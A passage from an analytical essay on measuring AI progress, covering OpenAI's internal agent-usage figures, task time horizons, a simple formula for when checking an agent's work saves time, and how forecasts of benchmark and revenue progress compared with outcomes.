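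In OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI system judged whether each session in the first half of the year had succeeded, and the analysis left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had also needed at least one human intervention. The Remote Labor Index shows why an AI judge may be too generous. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It also sells these agents and had set a public goal of building an "automated research intern" by September, which it says it met.

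According to the September report, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. OpenAI was counting how long the agents ran, so an agent that spent eight hours on a failed attempt added as much to the total as one that spent eight hours on a successful one. The figure is easy to misread as a measure of work completed. Fortune introduced Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, with the line that agents "now do three days work for every one its human researchers do".

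A survey in the November report gives better evidence that the agents are useful. The median researcher said they would rather have lost 40% of the team's headcount than the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect on their work, but few people would say that about a tool that barely helped.

If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's curve to OpenAI's October results, the agents' time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, would be about 2.2 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, or 18 times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) made a more detailed comparison at 80% success and found that horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

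Naam concludes that the well-known charts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He is right that a week-long horizon doesn't mean an agent can be left alone to do a week's worth of research. But part of the gap comes from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure performance. METR times people who don't know the project and therefore work slowly, whereas OpenAI counts a task as a failure for this purpose if a researcher had to step in even once. An agent that needs a quick correction during a three-hour task may still save the researcher much of that time.

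### Why high scores and modest usefulness go together

Benchmark makers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, and automatic grading also lets labs train models on huge numbers of such tasks. Models therefore improve fastest where success is easiest to define. A program can check the answer to an equation in a moment, but deciding whether an experiment was worth running takes an expert.

A benchmark task also includes everything the model needs to solve it, while a task at work often leaves much of this out. An employee knows that the director dislikes pie charts and that last year's figures used a different definition, though often nobody has written this down. Epoch AI's tasks were hard partly because models had to gather such context themselves.

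Then someone has to check the output. Suppose a task takes a researcher *T* hours, an agent does it properly with probability *p*, and checking takes *c* hours. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time with the agent is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

The agent saves time only if the time spent checking its work, *c*, is less than *pT*, the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the researcher would need to do the task alone. For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46%, a half-hour check brings the average down to about 2 hours and 7 minutes. If checking takes an hour and a half, the researcher would be slightly faster without the agent.

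In this example, raising *p* by one percentage point saves less than two minutes per task, while halving the half-hour check saves 15. A lab could help its customers more by making its agents' mistakes easier to spot than by gaining several points on a benchmark, though easier checking would not set a benchmark record.

The formula also suggests why usefulness can lag and then jump. Once an agent is reliable enough that nobody checks its work, *c* falls to nearly zero. Epoch AI's basic charts seem close to that point, but its research designs are far from it.

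### Forecasts of AI progress

None of this makes benchmark progress an illusion. People who made numerical forecasts about AI mostly expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, including his own, with 18 months of results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
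| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of his fellow panelists, so the typical forecast was further off than his. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030.

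Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress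 of this kind in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd was grading his own forecasts, and the conclusion supports his public argument in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. The FrontierMath comparison is also imperfect, because Todd made his forecast before Epoch AI corrected the test, and the corrections raised scores. But scores had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, before the correction, so his forecast was still too low. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark can't explain the open problems that AI has solved, because nobody had the answers.

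Most forecasters underestimated the models, but they were right that the rest of the economy would change slowly. They didn't expect large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted much faster progress than most forecasters did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that the measures they could check had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July, a preliminary estimate rose to 75%. The result also depends on the method of averaging. When they weighted every prediction equally instead of averaging by category, the mean for 2025 was already 75% and the median was 84%.

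The errors went in both directions. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress on the benchmark, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

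SWE-bench Verified is therefore an exception to Todd's "almost everyone", and its faulty tasks may help explain why. Both forecasts were above the ceiling of about 84% implied by OpenAI's audit. The forecasters may have judged the models' programming ability fairly well but trusted the test too much. Later models passed that ceiling, so the faulty tasks can be only part of the explanation.

### How small gains add up

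Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores, and now says that a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

The ECI's formula gives almost the same result. In it, steady progress adds a constant amount each year to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, models that improve at a constant 14 ECI points a year go from a score of 0.3% to 5% after one year, 50% after two and 95% after three. A forecaster who sees the score rise by about five points in the first year and expects the same rise in the second will predict about 10%, which is 40 points too low.

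A single gain can also be oversold because it is often smaller than the error in measuring it. Suppose every ECI score has an independent error of about two points. The difference between two scores then has an error of about 2.8 points, while a typical new record among reasoning models raised the best score by only 2.2 points.

Adding up successive gains does not add up their chance errors. When we add the twelve gains between o1-mini and Fable 5, each score in between is the end of one gain and the start of the next, so its error cancels out and only the errors in the first and last scores remain. The total rise of almost 26 points therefore also has an error of about 2.8 points. Someone could have reasonably dismissed each of the twelve records as noise and still missed nearly two years of progress.

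If developers trained each new generation of models harder for the benchmarks than the last, the errors would grow over time instead of canceling, and the total would be inflated too. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in its November report on Anthropic that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. That estimate is open to the same error because it rests partly on the ECI, so it can't be used to check whether the ECI exaggerates progress.

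Tests on real work can help answer that question, and their results have also risen. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index grew sixfold in less than a year, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success on tasks of two to four hours in seven months. Better harnesses and changes in what people delegate explain some of this, but models that had only learned to take tests would be unlikely to improve this much.
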